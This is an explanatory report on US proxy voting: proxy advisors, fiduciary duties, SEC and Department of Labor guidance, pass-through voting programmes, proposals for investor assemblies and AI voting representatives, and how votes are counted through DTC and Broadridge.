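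State laws like the one in Kansas would make it more expensive for an advisor to oppose management than to support it. Management already wins nearly every vote, and advisors are one of the few regular sources of opposition. Critics of ISS's consulting business, by contrast, worry that advisors may be too lenient with management.

### Glass Lewis's four perspectives

In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that it would stop giving a single house view. Clients will instead choose among four research perspectives, and can use one as the starting point for a custom policy. Glass Lewis published details in September 2026 and plans to introduce the perspectives a year later, keeping its benchmark for the 2027 season. Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed ‘Four Perspectives’ Proxy Voting Research Model* (2026) explains how the perspectives differ.

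| Perspective | High shareholder returns | Numerical targets for board diversity | Environmental and social proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Fundamentals | Can earn a company more latitude on pay and governance | No | Presumed immaterial unless harm is demonstrable |
| Foundational Governance | No formal role | No | Presumed immaterial unless harm is demonstrable |
| Global Stewardship | No formal role | Yes | Depends on the industry's risks and the company's gaps |
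| Sustainability Focused | No formal role | Yes | Generally supported where the risk is material and the company has not done enough |

The effect on pressure will vary by company. Suppose a chief executive's pay is very high and the company's returns are in the top quarter of its peers. Glass Lewis may support the package under its Business Fundamentals perspective and oppose it under the other three. If a negative recommendation still moves about 13 points of the vote, and clients who account for a third of those points choose Business Fundamentals, the opposition it adds shrinks to about 9 points. If the company's returns were poor, Glass Lewis might oppose the same pay under all four perspectives, and little would change. So the extra latitude goes to companies with high share prices, including any whose price is high because nobody has yet found a serious fault.

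Boards will also risk less by ignoring some votes. If an environmental proposal wins a majority and the board does nothing, this will not count against the directors under Business Fundamentals or Foundational Governance unless the matter is considered financially material. Under a single benchmark, every client who used it would have received the same recommendation about those directors.

The change may matter less than it seems, because most Glass Lewis clients already use a custom or thematic policy. It could also make opposition more convincing, since if all four perspectives lead to a vote against a board, the board can't blame one firm's ideology. The greater loss may be a common reference point. Asset managers have legal reasons not to agree on votes, but each could read the benchmark and expect many others to act on it. Crozier and colleagues say those benchmarks help companies and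 their advisers predict results, and Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Shifts To Multi-Perspective Research Model* (2026) says companies should expect different recommendations for different shareholders. Some managers may use no outside benchmark. JPMorgan Chase planned to replace proxy advisors with its own AI platform in 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *New Proxy Advisor Developments* (2026).

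## Must funds vote, and whose interests must the vote serve?

US law does not require asset managers to vote every share, but many believe it does, which is partly why managers buy advice on thousands of ballots. A manager who has agreed to vote for a client must do so in the client's interest, but the two can agree that the manager will vote only on some matters, or on none.

### Care and loyalty

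A fiduciary handles another person's affairs and has to put that person's interests first. The duty has two main parts. Care, which pension law calls prudence, means finding out enough to make a sensible decision. Loyalty means not sacrificing the client's interests to the fiduciary's own or anyone else's.

A manager breaches the duty of care by voting for a merger without reading the terms, and the duty of loyalty by voting for a merger it thinks is bad for the client because its parent bank will earn a fee. In 2002 Deutsche Asset Management planned to vote about 17 million Hewlett-Packard shares against the purchase of Compaq, but switched its vote while its parent bank was working for Hewlett-Packard on the deal. The manager later paid the SEC a $750,000 penalty for not telling its clients about the conflict.

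A manager who studies a merger and votes honestly has met both legal duties, even if the vote turns out to be wrong.

### From one letter to voting every share

The Department of Labor supervises private-sector pension plans. In a 1988 letter about the cosmetics company Avon's pension plan, it took the position that managing a plan's shares includes voting them, and that whoever votes them must act for "the exclusive benefit of plan participants". Many practitioners trace today's voting habits to this letter, according to *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), a speech by the SEC official who oversees asset managers.

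The SEC adopted a similar principle in 2003 for the managers it regulates, which US law calls investment advisers. Mondaq summarizes the rule as requiring a manager with authority to vote to have written policies designed to ensure that it votes in clients' best interests and deals with serious conflicts of interest. The Commission wrote at the time that the duty of care includes voting clients' shares, but that a manager could skip a vote that would cost the client more than the client was likely to gain.

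The habit of voting on everything grew out of the conflicts part of the rule. A manager that runs a company's retirement plan, for example, has a conflict when it votes on that company's executive pay. In 2004 the SEC's staff wrote to two proxy advisors, Egan-Jones and ISS, that a manager could address such a conflict by following an independent advisor's recommendation. This made sense for conflicted votes, but managers began to follow advisors on ordinary votes too, and Daly concedes that the SEC was slow to step in. Akin Gump's *SEC Guidance on Proxy Voting for Investment Advisers and Proxy Advisory Firms* reports that managers also read the two letters as requiring them to vote on everything.

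Not voting seemed riskier to managers than following a proxy advisor, because a manager who follows an advisor has a report to show an examiner, while one who skips a vote has to explain why. The voting platform also made it easy to vote on everything, since the ballot arrived already filled in.

The SEC's staff tried to correct the misreading in 2014. Reinhart's *SEC Staff Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting by Investment Advisors* lists arrangements that the staff accepted, including ignoring some types of proposals, voting with the company's management unless the investment manager decided otherwise, and not voting at all. The staff withdrew the 2004 letters in 2018. In 2019 the commissioners themselves endorsed similar arrangements in *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. Most large managers kept voting on nearly every proposal.

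The 2019 guidance set a stricter standard for the votes a manager does cast. It required managers to "conduct a reasonable investigation" into the matters being voted on, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *New SEC Proxy Voting Guidance*, and a merger may call for a more detailed analysis. In 2020 the SEC advised managers whose platforms submit ballots automatically to consider how they would handle new information that arrived before the voting deadline, such as a company's reply to a proxy advisor's report. The SEC withdrew this advice in its *Proxy Voting Advice* (2022).

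### The guidance of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the SEC (2026) published a supplement to the 2019 guidance, which sets out several alternatives to voting every share.

| Arrangement | What the manager does | Who decides the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Not voting | Sends in no ballot | The other shareholders |
| Abstaining | Marks the ballot "abstain", which still counts towards the quorum | The other shareholders |
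| Mirror voting | Copies the other shareholders' proportions | The other shareholders |
| Pass-through voting | Splits the fund's votes according to its investors' stated preferences | The fund's investors |
| Hybrid | Votes only on chosen matters, such as mergers and contested elections | The manager, on those matters |

The manager must disclose the arrangement fully, and the client must give informed consent. Almazora adds that if a contract gives the manager broad discretion and doesn't mention voting, the SEC treats it as including the power to vote, so a manager with such a contract can't just stop voting.

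An index fund manager's client is legally the fund, not the people who invest in it, so the fund's board would normally be the one to consent to the change. Investors would probably learn of it from a fund document that few people read, and could object only by moving their money elsewhere.

The SEC directs its advice mainly at managers of passive strategies, meaning index funds and some funds that choose shares by computer model. It asks them to consider whether taking responsibility for votes is inconsistent with what the client wants from the investment. Daly had made the same point about index funds in January, and added that many managers of model-driven funds see votes on directors as irrelevant to their strategy. The day after the guidance came out, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said managers of index funds should also weigh whether voting research suits a low-cost product. According to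 EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026), he said the aim was neither to increase nor to reduce voting. But every arrangement in the table reduces the manager's own say, so wide use of these arrangements would mean boards face fewer votes that professional investors have considered.

Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026) predicts that the guidance will substantially change how the Big Three vote. It may, though managers made little use of similar freedom after 2014 and 2019. They have more reason to use it now, because Texas and other states are suing the Big Three over how they used their influence as shareholders.

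### Would savers gain if index funds stopped voting?

The cost argument depends on whose costs and gains count. Since 2003, the SEC's test has compared the cost of voting with the gain to the client. In the earlier example of a $1.6 billion holding, research on a vote was worth $640 a year to the manager and $1.6 million to savers. A manager that stopped voting those shares would be saving its own money. A small manager might have only $2 million in the same company. Its votes would almost never change a result, so suppose that opposing management raises the company's value by only 0.01% on average, and that research finds a problem one time in ten. The expected gain to its clients is $20, so skipping the vote is clearly reasonable. The cost argument is therefore strongest for small holders, but the managers of passive funds include the largest holders.

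Supporters also say that a manager that doesn't vote has no conflict of interest, because it can't use savers' shares to please a corporate customer or promote a political cause. But a manager that wants to keep a company's retirement business may welcome a lawful reason not to vote against its chief executive's pay, so not voting can also favor a corporate customer.

The argument from the mandate is weaker than it looks. An index fund promises only the return of the index, which limits the shares it can buy and sell but doesn't settle how it should vote them. If a vote makes a company more valuable, the index rises too, so the fund still tracks it exactly and its savers are better off.

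The main argument against the Big Three abstaining is that boards would face less pressure. Suppose the Big Three hold 22% of a company, its executives hold 15%, and 80% of all shares normally vote. The executives cast about 19% of the votes. If the Big Three stop voting, the executives cast about 26% without buying any more shares. Boards would also have less reason to follow the Big Three's published policies, which can affect a company even if it never loses a vote. One recount of past votes found that mirror voting would have changed almost none of the results, but a recount can't measure this influence.

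Not voting also makes mergers harder to pass, because they usually need a majority of all outstanding shares. In the same example, the other shareholders cast 58% of all shares, so a merger would need about 86% of their votes. Index funds that meant to stay out of the decision could block a deal that most voters wanted. This is a good reason to prefer the hybrid arrangement, which lets the manager keep its vote on mergers.

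### Pension plans and the Department of Labor

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires fiduciaries of private-sector pension plans to act prudently and solely in the interest of the plan's members, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable expenses. Which regulator's rules apply to voting can depend on how the plan invests, even for two employees with nearly identical S&P 500 funds. If a plan buys units of a mutual fund, ERISA treats the units, but not the shares the fund holds, as the plan's property, so the SEC's rules cover the voting. If the plan uses a collective trust, a pooled fund that a bank runs for retirement plans, ERISA applies to the shares themselves.

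The department has changed its position on voting several times since the Avon letter.

| Year | The department's position |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Vote when the result may affect the value of the plan's shares, taking cost into account |
| 2008 | Do not vote if voting is likely to cost the plan more than it gains |
| 2016 | Return to the 1994 position |
| 2020 | No duty to vote every share; plans may adopt a policy of skipping small holdings or matters unlikely to affect value |
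| 2022 | Drops the 2020 statement and the policies that went with it, so that plans do not become indifferent to their votes |

Republican administrations took the 2008 and 2020 positions, and Democratic ones took the others. In 2025 the department said it would replace the 2022 rule. These changes have mattered less in practice than the party split suggests, because throughout them a plan could consider cost and had to vote for its members' financial benefit.

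The Department of Labor addressed proxy advisors in Technical Release 2026-01. Haynes Boone's *DOL Guidance Clarifies Proxy Advisors May Be Fiduciaries* (2026) explains that an advisor is a fiduciary of a plan if it controls how the plan's shares are voted, or if it gives investment advice for a fee on how to vote them. An advisor whose platform submits a plan's ballots without anyone at the plan checking them could well be a fiduciary. ERISA fiduciaries are personally liable for losses their breaches cause, so fiduciary status could make proxy advice more expensive for pension plans. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells an AI system for voting a plan's shares.

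Spence v. American Airlines shows that an employer can be liable for how its asset manager votes. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued the airline and its benefits committee in 2023. He argued that they had let BlackRock, which managed much of the retirement plan's money, use the plan's shares to pursue environmental and social goals. One example was BlackRock's support in 2021 for Exxon Mobil board candidates whom an activist fund had nominated partly over climate strategy.

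In January 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor found that the airline had acted prudently, because it monitored its managers much as other large plans did, but disloyally. BlackRock was a large shareholder in the airline and held its debt, and he concluded that the airline had let this relationship and its own corporate goals influence how it ran the plan. In September 2025 he awarded no damages, because Spence had not proved that the members lost money. But he barred the airline from allowing votes on the plan's behalf for non-financial ends, and ordered it to add two independent members to the benefits committee and certify its compliance every year.

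A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty without causing a loss, because the duty concerns motives, not returns. The focus on motives also makes the order hard to apply. BlackRock said it backed the Exxon directors because it thought the company was badly prepared for a fall in oil demand, which is a financial reason whether or not it was right. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, but an employer that wants to avoid a similar suit may well prefer a manager who always votes with the board.

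### How Britain draws the line

British pension trustees must also use their powers in members' best interests, which courts normally take to mean financial interests. The principle comes from Cowan v Scargill, a 1984 case in which the mineworkers' union wanted its pension scheme to stop investing abroad and in industries that competed with coal. But the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2014 that trustees may sometimes act on a non-financial concern. They must have good reason to think members share it, and acting on it must not risk significant financial harm. The order against American Airlines doesn't allow this exception.

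Trustees and asset managers in Britain don't have to vote every share. Most larger pension schemes must publish a policy on voting and report each year on how their votes were used. Managers must publish a policy on how they engage with companies and vote, or explain why they don't have one.

### What the duty asks of a manager who uses AI

Daly ended his January 2026 speech by recommending AI for proxy voting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026) reports that he imagined an AI agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, compares them with a manager's stated values and drafts recommendations at almost no cost. He added that people must train these systems and review their output, that managers should be able to explain and audit how they use them, and that AI should support human judgment, not replace it. NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment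 Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes* contrasts his position with that of former SEC chair Gary Gensler, who often warned of the danger of too many firms relying on the same few AI providers.

Daly didn't say how much review is enough, which matters a great deal for a large manager. Vanguard votes on about 190,000 proposals a year. If someone spent two minutes checking each AI recommendation, it would take about 6,300 hours, or three to four people working full time. At ten minutes each, it would take about 18 people, nearly as many as the 21 Bebchuk and Hirst once counted on Vanguard's whole stewardship team. A manager could save time by checking only the recommendations to oppose management, but then nobody would notice when the system wrongly recommended approving a pay plan.

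Managers' existing duties give some guidance on using AI to vote. A manager would find it hard to show the "reasonable investigation" that the SEC expects if an AI system cast a vote on a disputed merger and nobody reviewed it. The duty of loyalty could become an issue if a manager used a Google model to recommend votes at the annual meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent. Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities* notes that managers must also keep voting records that the SEC can inspect. An AI system's analysis probably belongs in those records if it affected the decision.

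Daly said he was speaking for himself, and his speech does not bind the commissioners or a court. The 2019 and 2026 guidance carries more weight because the Commission issued it, but it too is only the SEC's reading of the law. The 2003 rule and the statute behind it do bind managers. A manager that votes shares covered by ERISA must also follow pension law, which lets plan members sue over a careless vote whatever an SEC official has encouraged.

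## Do savers regain control when funds let them choose how to vote?

Pass-through voting returns some of the voting power that savers give up by investing through a fund, and the SEC (2026) accepts it as an alternative to leaving every vote to the asset manager. But savers usually choose a general voting policy from a short menu rather than voting at particular companies. Few have chosen a policy so far, and the manager still votes for the rest.

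### How a saver's choice reaches the ballot

In 2022 BlackRock began letting institutional clients, such as pension funds, choose how to vote. In February 2024 it extended the choice to more than three million accounts holding its iShares Core S&P 500 ETF, so a saver with $10,000 in that fund may now be able to pick a voting policy. Vanguard started in 2023 and offers the choice to individuals, financial advisers, college savings plans and employers that sponsor retirement plans (Vanguard, 2026).

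1. The investor picks one policy. Vanguard applies it to all of the investor's participating funds, including any that join later.
2. The manager works out what share of each fund's assets stands behind each policy.
3. When a company holds a meeting, the manager or a proxy advisor applies each policy to every item on the ballot.
4. The fund splits its votes in the same proportions. The manager's stewardship team decides the votes of everyone who did not choose.

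Suppose a fund holds 10 million shares of a company, and investors with 5% of the fund's assets have chosen a voting policy. The company's board asks shareholders to approve a pay plan, and the fund manager's team decides to oppose it.

| Investors' choice | Share of the fund | Votes on the pay plan |
|---|---|---|
| Vote with the company's board | 2% | 200,000 for |
| A proxy advisor's policy that favours the plan | 1% | 100,000 for |
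| A proxy advisor's policy that opposes the plan | 1% | 100,000 against |
| The manager's own policy | 1% | 100,000 against |
| No choice | 95% | 9,500,000 against |

The fund casts 300,000 votes for the plan and 9.7 million against. If the manager's team had liked the plan and investors had made the same choices, the fund would have cast 9.9 million votes for it and 100,000 against.

The effect on the company is smaller still. If the manager's funds hold 8% of the company's shares and the same proportion of investors leave the manager's voting policy in every fund, those investors direct the votes on 0.32% of the company's shares.

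### How many investors choose

In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) report that only 2% of the individual investors Vanguard offered a choice of voting policies had chosen one. Of those, 40% picked Vanguard's own policy, which they would have had anyway.

Vanguard (2026) counted 507,000 participating investors with $151 billion in September 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. But Vanguard had also offered the choice to many more people. Eligible assets rose from $264 billion in eight funds (Vanguard, 2025) to about $4 trillion. For 2026, Vanguard added its S&P 500 fund, whose two share classes held $645 billion and $769 billion (ThinkAdvisor, 2025).

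BlackRock's programme shows the same pattern. Hart and colleagues give its figures for the end of 2023, and BlackRock gives those for June 2026.

| Programme | Eligible assets | Participating assets | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, 2025 | $264 billion | $9 billion | 3.4% |
| Vanguard, 2026 | about $4 trillion | $151 billion | 3.8% |
| BlackRock, end of 2023 | $2.6 trillion | almost $600 billion | 23% |
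| BlackRock, June 2026 | $3.96 trillion | $923 billion | 23% |

Take-up has hardly changed at either firm. It is probably higher at BlackRock because its programme started with institutions, which often have their own staff and voting policies. Even so, participating clients hold only about a tenth of BlackRock's $8.79 trillion in index equity.

State Street's clients can choose a voting policy from a menu, and State Street votes for those who don't. State Street Global Advisors (2025) reported that adoption among US fund investors had grown by 63%, but that growth is hard to interpret without a starting figure. According to Hart and colleagues, neither State Street nor BlackRock publishes the percentage of individual investors who have enrolled.

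Vanguard has tried to make choosing easier. Since March 2026, investors who vote their own shares on ProxyVote, a website run by Broadridge, can pick a fund policy immediately afterwards (Broadridge, 2026). They can also ask Amazon's Alexa for a link. In research cited by Vanguard (2026), 57% of investors said they wanted to take part in such a programme, but the 507,000 who have done so are about 2.3% of the 22 million eligible. Choosing a policy takes more time than answering a survey and, for the saver with $10,000, directs about a tenth of one vote at Vertiv.

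Vanguard plans to open the programme to all its US equity index funds by the end of 2027. Investors have already chosen voting policies for another $120 billion in funds that will join, so the total will keep rising even if take-up does not.

Nearly 80 employers also take part on behalf of more than a million members of their retirement plans. Members gain no say when their employer picks the policy, and an employer worried about a lawsuit like the one against American Airlines may prefer a policy of always voting with the board.

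### What they choose, and who wrote it

Vanguard's menu has five options, two of them from proxy advisors. Egan-Jones supplies the Wealth-Focused policy, and Glass Lewis supplies the ESG policy, which gives weight to environmental, social and governance concerns. The table shows how participants' money was divided. Percentages do not always add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
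|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote with the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Vanguard fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | not offered | not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror voting | not offered | not offered | 1% | 1% |
| Not voting | 2% | 2% | withdrawn | withdrawn |

These figures don't show that savers have changed their minds, because both the menu and the eligible funds changed. They also measure the amount of money, not the number of people. The average participant had about $110,000 in the programme in 2025 and about $300,000 in 2026, so large accounts probably had more influence on the latest result. Among investors with Vanguard accounts, 38% of those under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80.

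Hart and colleagues argue that if many savers chose how to vote, power would move from index managers to proxy advisors and become concentrated again. At Vanguard, company boards have gained more of that power than proxy advisors have. Just over half of the money that moved away from Vanguard's own voting policy in 2026 went to the policy of voting with the board. Those investors got the policy they chose, but their votes no longer put any pressure on the board.

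The choice matters most to savers who disagree with the default. Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals it considered at US companies in 2025, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard releases investment stewardship report* (2026). A saver who would have backed some of them could choose the ESG policy, but that policy covers only about $18 billion, or less than half a percent of eligible assets.

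The manager also decides which policies savers can choose from. Hart and colleagues consider this a large part of the power, because savers can only react to policies that others have written. BlackRock offers 16 outside policies, seven each from ISS and Glass Lewis and two from Egan-Jones. Glass Lewis plans to give up one of these, its benchmark policy, after the 2027 season, so someone will have to find a replacement for the clients who picked it. A BlackRock client with a separately managed account, a portfolio that BlackRock runs for that client alone, can override the policy on a particular vote, but a saver in a pooled fund can't, for example, support the board on everything except a merger.

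### Exxon Mobil's standing instruction

Exxon Mobil lets individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board, which they can override later. This works like the board-aligned policy on Vanguard's menu, except that Exxon Mobil offers no other policy.

Suppose the company has 100 shares. Institutions own 60 and vote 54 of them, while individuals own 40 and vote 10. A shareholder proposal needs more than half of those 64 votes, or at least 33. Now suppose the owners of 10 unvoted shares enroll, and all 10 votes go to the board. The proposal then needs at least 38 of 74 votes, so supporters have to win 38 of the original 64 (59%) instead of 33.

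Some individual shareholders trust the board and would have voted with it if voting were less trouble, so the programme may represent them better than not voting did. But they give the instruction before they know what the board will ask for. A shareholder who enrolls in a good year will also support the board after a bad one, unless they notice and step in.

### An assembly of investors chosen by lot

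The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and the political theorist Hélène Landemore think most savers will never spend time on voting, and that a small group should do it for them. They propose an investor assembly that would advise an index fund on environmental, social and political votes. It would be modelled on the citizens' assemblies that governments have used to discuss questions such as abortion and climate policy.

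1. The fund draws 150 investors by lot. Someone with $20,000 in the fund is twice as likely to be drawn as someone with $10,000, but each member has one vote. The fund balances the group so that it resembles its investors as a whole.
2. Members meet for a weekend in the autumn and choose at least two topics. A committee of members picks the experts and the information that the assembly will receive.
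3. They study the material for a month, then meet for a second weekend and write voting guidelines. One might be to support cuts in carbon emissions that cost no more than $100 a ton.
4. The fund applies the guidelines in the next proxy season. At first it could overrule them, but it would have to explain why in detail.

Investors could opt out and choose their own policy, even after seeing the guidelines. The assembly therefore changes the default, which the manager sets under pass-through voting.

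A group of 150 is big enough to include most points of view. The chance that it contains at least one member of a group that makes up a fraction *x* of investors is 1 − (1 − *x*)^150, which is 95% for a group of 2%. But a close vote could go the wrong way. If 49% of all investors hold a view, it would win a simple majority in the assembly about 37% of the time. Hart and colleagues therefore suggest a 60% threshold, which cuts the risk to about 0.3%. (They give slightly lower figures for both risks, but their own formula leads to these.)

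Hart and colleagues estimate that the assembly would cost $1.1 million a year, or about a cent for a saver with $10,000 in Vanguard's S&P 500 funds. That is 0.23% of the roughly $480 million in fees those funds earn. It would be a large increase in stewardship spending, which takes less than 0.2% of the Big Three's fees. They expect some savings on staff, but the stewardship team would still have to judge directors, pay and mergers, because an assembly that discusses animal welfare wouldn't catch a badly run company.

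People drawn by lot may know little about companies, but Hart and colleagues argue that experts can explain to them what a policy costs, and that whether to accept a lower return for more humane slaughter is a moral question. They also think companies would find it harder to influence these members than to influence proxy advisors, because members could stay anonymous and would have no career in the field to protect.

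They regard self-selection as the weakest point, because people with busy jobs may refuse and people with strong views may be keen to attend. Setting the agenda only after the draw would help, and the fund could survey its investors beforehand to check whether the group is typical of them.

The law could also limit an assembly. Hart and colleagues argue that a fund client's best interests need not be only financial, and note that ISS already offers a Catholic policy that supports proposals to end tobacco production. That argument is weaker for pension assets under ERISA, and the American Airlines order shows that a judge may forbid votes for non-financial ends. The SEC's plan to abolish the shareholder proposal rule could leave an assembly with fewer proposals to vote on.

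In the closest test, in early 2024, a Dutch pension fund brought 55 randomly drawn members to Utrecht for three days. They approved 49 proposals on responsible investment, which the fund's board did not have to adopt. In 2025, a panel of 56 Norwegians made 19 recommendations about the use of the country's oil fund, but they took part as citizens and, unlike fund customers, could not take their money elsewhere. Both trials show that ordinary people are willing to deliberate and make recommendations. Hart and colleagues report no test at a large index fund, and none that measured whether an assembly changed a company's behaviour.

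### An AI representative for each saver

Landemore also co-wrote a competing proposal, *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025). It suggests giving each investor a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that predicts how they would vote and votes for them. This system could in principle represent every investor in the fund, while an assembly hears only 150 people.

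The investor would answer questions, some of them open-ended, about their background and views. The model could use the answers as context for each prediction, or developers could train it further on the investor's own decisions. For every proposal, the model would estimate the probability that the investor would vote yes. The fund would multiply each probability by the investor's share of the fund and add up the results. Investors would get an explanation of each vote and could correct the model.

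Suppose a fund has three investors, and the model makes these estimates about a proposal.

| Investor | Share of the fund | Estimated chance of a yes | Contribution to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45% | 90% | 40.5% |
| Ben | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Carla | 25% | 40% | 10% |

Support comes to 62.5%. But if the fund first rounds each estimate to yes or no, only Ana counts as a yes, and support falls to 45%. Fulay and colleagues allow either method, and would also let the fund cast all its votes with the majority. Whoever designs the system could therefore decide the result without changing any investor's answers. If the asset manager designs it, the manager keeps much of the power it has over today's menus.

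The proposal could also fail, as the menus did, because too few savers take part. Fulay and colleagues expect long interviews to give better predictions, yet only about one in 40 eligible Vanguard investors has picked from a list of five policies. A model could guess the views of savers who aren't interviewed from their age or income, but language models tend to predict some groups less accurately than others and can caricature them. A model's errors could also affect many savers at once.

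Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who would be responsible if a representative misread its investor, and that people who delegate every decision may stop paying attention. They answer that most small investors participate so little now that they have little influence to lose. Explanations of surprising votes might interest some of them. This argument is plausible for savers who now leave everything to the manager, but less so for those who already vote their own shares.

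Fulay and colleagues present a proposal and a research plan, not an experiment. Earlier studies they cite found that language models could predict people's votes on new policy statements from their previous votes, and that long interviews improved predictions of survey answers. Votes on shareholder proposals may be harder to predict, because many savers have no opinion on them. Fulay and colleagues suggest collecting investors' real votes on past proposals and checking the models' predictions against those votes.

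They also hope the models will one day predict how investors would vote if they had time to study each proposal. Past votes can't test this, because the investors hadn't studied the proposals. An investor assembly could test it, because its members would study a proposal before voting, and researchers could compare their votes with the models' predictions for the same people.

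## Are the votes counted correctly?

A fund's voting instruction still has to reach the company's count, whoever chooses the vote. At most meetings the count is accurate enough to produce the right result because the margins are wide, but in a close contest the errors can be larger than the margin. An error can also cost an investor a lot of money without changing who wins.

### From the record date to the inspector of elections

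In the late 1960s, Wall Street fell behind on the paperwork of moving share certificates from sellers to buyers, so the industry stopped moving them. The Depository Trust Company (DTC), formed in 1973, holds most US shares for banks and brokers. Companies register those shares in the name of DTC's nominee, Cede & Co. When investors trade, only the books of DTC and its members change. The shares sit in one undivided pool, so no particular share belongs to a particular investor.

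A minority of investors, called registered owners, still appear on the company's register under their own names and send their votes straight to whoever counts them. The rest are beneficial owners, whose votes take a longer route. Laster (2016), in *In re Appraisal of Dell*, a Delaware court opinion, traced that route in detail and called the system "Byzantine and path-dependent". For a fund with 10,000 shares, it works like this:

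1. The company's board sets a record date, often several weeks before the meeting. Whoever holds the shares on that date can vote them, even after selling them the next day.
2. DTC lists how many shares each bank and broker held on the record date. It signs an omnibus proxy, a single document that passes Cede's votes on to them. The fund's custodian, the bank that keeps its shares, receives the 10,000 votes along with those of its other clients.
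3. The custodian has hired Broadridge to collect voting instructions and has authorized it to vote on the custodian's behalf.
4. The fund's manager enters its vote on a platform such as the one ISS runs, and the platform sends it to Broadridge.
5. Broadridge adds up the instructions and sends in a proxy that shows one total for each bank or broker, without naming the investors.
6. A tabulator, often the firm that keeps the company's register, checks the totals against DTC's list. An inspector of elections certifies the result.

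A vote can go astray at several of these points.

| Where | What can go wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Record date | The fund has lent its shares | The borrower, or whoever bought from the borrower, has the vote |
| Broker's records | The broker credits customers with more shares than it holds at DTC | Two investors may vote the same share |
| Voting platform | A new ballot replaces an old one | The investor's instruction disappears |
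| Between banks | One bank holds shares through another and the authorization is missing | The tabulator rejects valid votes |
| Counting | An inspector misjudges which of several cards is the latest | The vote goes to the wrong side |

The SEC's *Concept Release on the U.S. Proxy System* (2010), a request for public comment, explained that investors could not check for such errors because no single participant had all the information needed to confirm that a vote had arrived and that the tabulator had recorded it correctly.

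### Why a lent share takes its vote along

Funds lend shares to earn a fee. The borrower is often a short seller, who sells the shares at once. The buyer has paid for ordinary shares and expects to vote them, so the lender can't keep the votes. To vote, the lender has to get the shares back before the record date.

Brokers also lend shares that their customers have bought with borrowed money. The customers agree to this when they open the account, but usually don't know when it happens.

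Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, all in accounts at one broker. Owen has 400, Priya 300 and Rosa 300, and Rosa bought hers partly with a loan from the broker. The broker lends 200 of Rosa's shares to a short seller, who sells them to Sam, a customer of another broker.

| Broker | Shares shown in customers' accounts | Shares held at DTC |
|---|---|---|
| First broker (Owen, Priya, Rosa) | 1,000 | 800 |
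| Second broker (Sam) | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,000 |

If everyone votes, the two brokers receive instructions for 1,200 votes on 1,000 shares. This is over-voting, and the first broker can deal with it in two main ways.

The broker can allocate its 800 votes before it sends out voting forms. Owen and Priya paid for their shares in full, so they normally come first, and Rosa gets a form for only 100 shares. If Owen then ignores his form, 400 votes go unused even though Rosa wanted to cast 200 more.

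The cheaper method is to send forms for all 1,000 shares and correct the total only if too many votes come back. That seldom happens because, according to what brokers told the SEC, only 20% to 30% of their individual customers usually vote. Suppose Owen ignores his form while Priya and Rosa vote 300 shares each. The broker submits 600 votes, fewer than the 800 it is allowed, and the tabulator accepts them. But Rosa has voted 200 shares that Sam can vote too, and the total looks right only because she has in effect used some of Owen's votes.

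If all three vote, the broker has to cut 200 votes, either from shares it owns itself or from its customers' instructions. If it sends in too many votes, some tabulators accept the first 800 and refuse the rest. Others refuse all of the broker's votes, including the 800 valid ones.

A late delivery causes the same mismatch, because the buyer's broker usually credits the buyer's account before the shares arrive. SEC staff found that undelivered shares fell from a daily average of 2.21 billion to 0.25 billion after the SEC tightened its rules in October 2008.

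### Do funds call their shares back to vote?

A fund that wants to recall shares it has lent often doesn't know in time what shareholders will vote on, since companies usually send out the proxy statement after the record date. The SEC noted in 2010 that some lenders learned of important votes too late, and suggested that companies publish their agendas earlier.

*The Role of Institutional Investors in Voting* (2015), by Reena Aggarwal, Pedro Saffi and Jason Sturgess, found that some institutions held back or recalled lendable shares before record dates, and did so more at companies with poor performance or weak governance. More recalls went with less support for management at the meeting. Institutions therefore seem to value the votes most likely to matter, though the finding doesn't mean that they recall most of the shares they have lent.

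An index fund has a reason to leave its shares on loan instead of calling them back to vote. The fund alone would lose the lending income, but its rivals would share any benefit from a better vote. For example, if a fund has lent a tenth of a $1.6 billion holding for 0.25% a year, calling the shares back for two weeks would lose it about $15,000.

Some people also appear to borrow shares in order to vote them. *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (2007), by Susan Christoffersen, Christopher Geczy and colleagues, found an active market for votes in US share lending, in which the average vote sold for nothing. Trading was heavier at badly performing companies and when the vote was close, and it was associated with more opposition to management. The researchers think shareholders who know little about a proposal pass their votes to others who know more. That would improve the result if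 the borrowers want the company to do well, but lending data can't show what they want.

### Empty voting

Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, coined the term "empty voting" for voting without a matching economic stake. Corporate law normally ties votes to shares because an owner who will bear the gain or loss has a reason to vote carefully. Financial contracts make it easy to separate the vote from that gain or loss.

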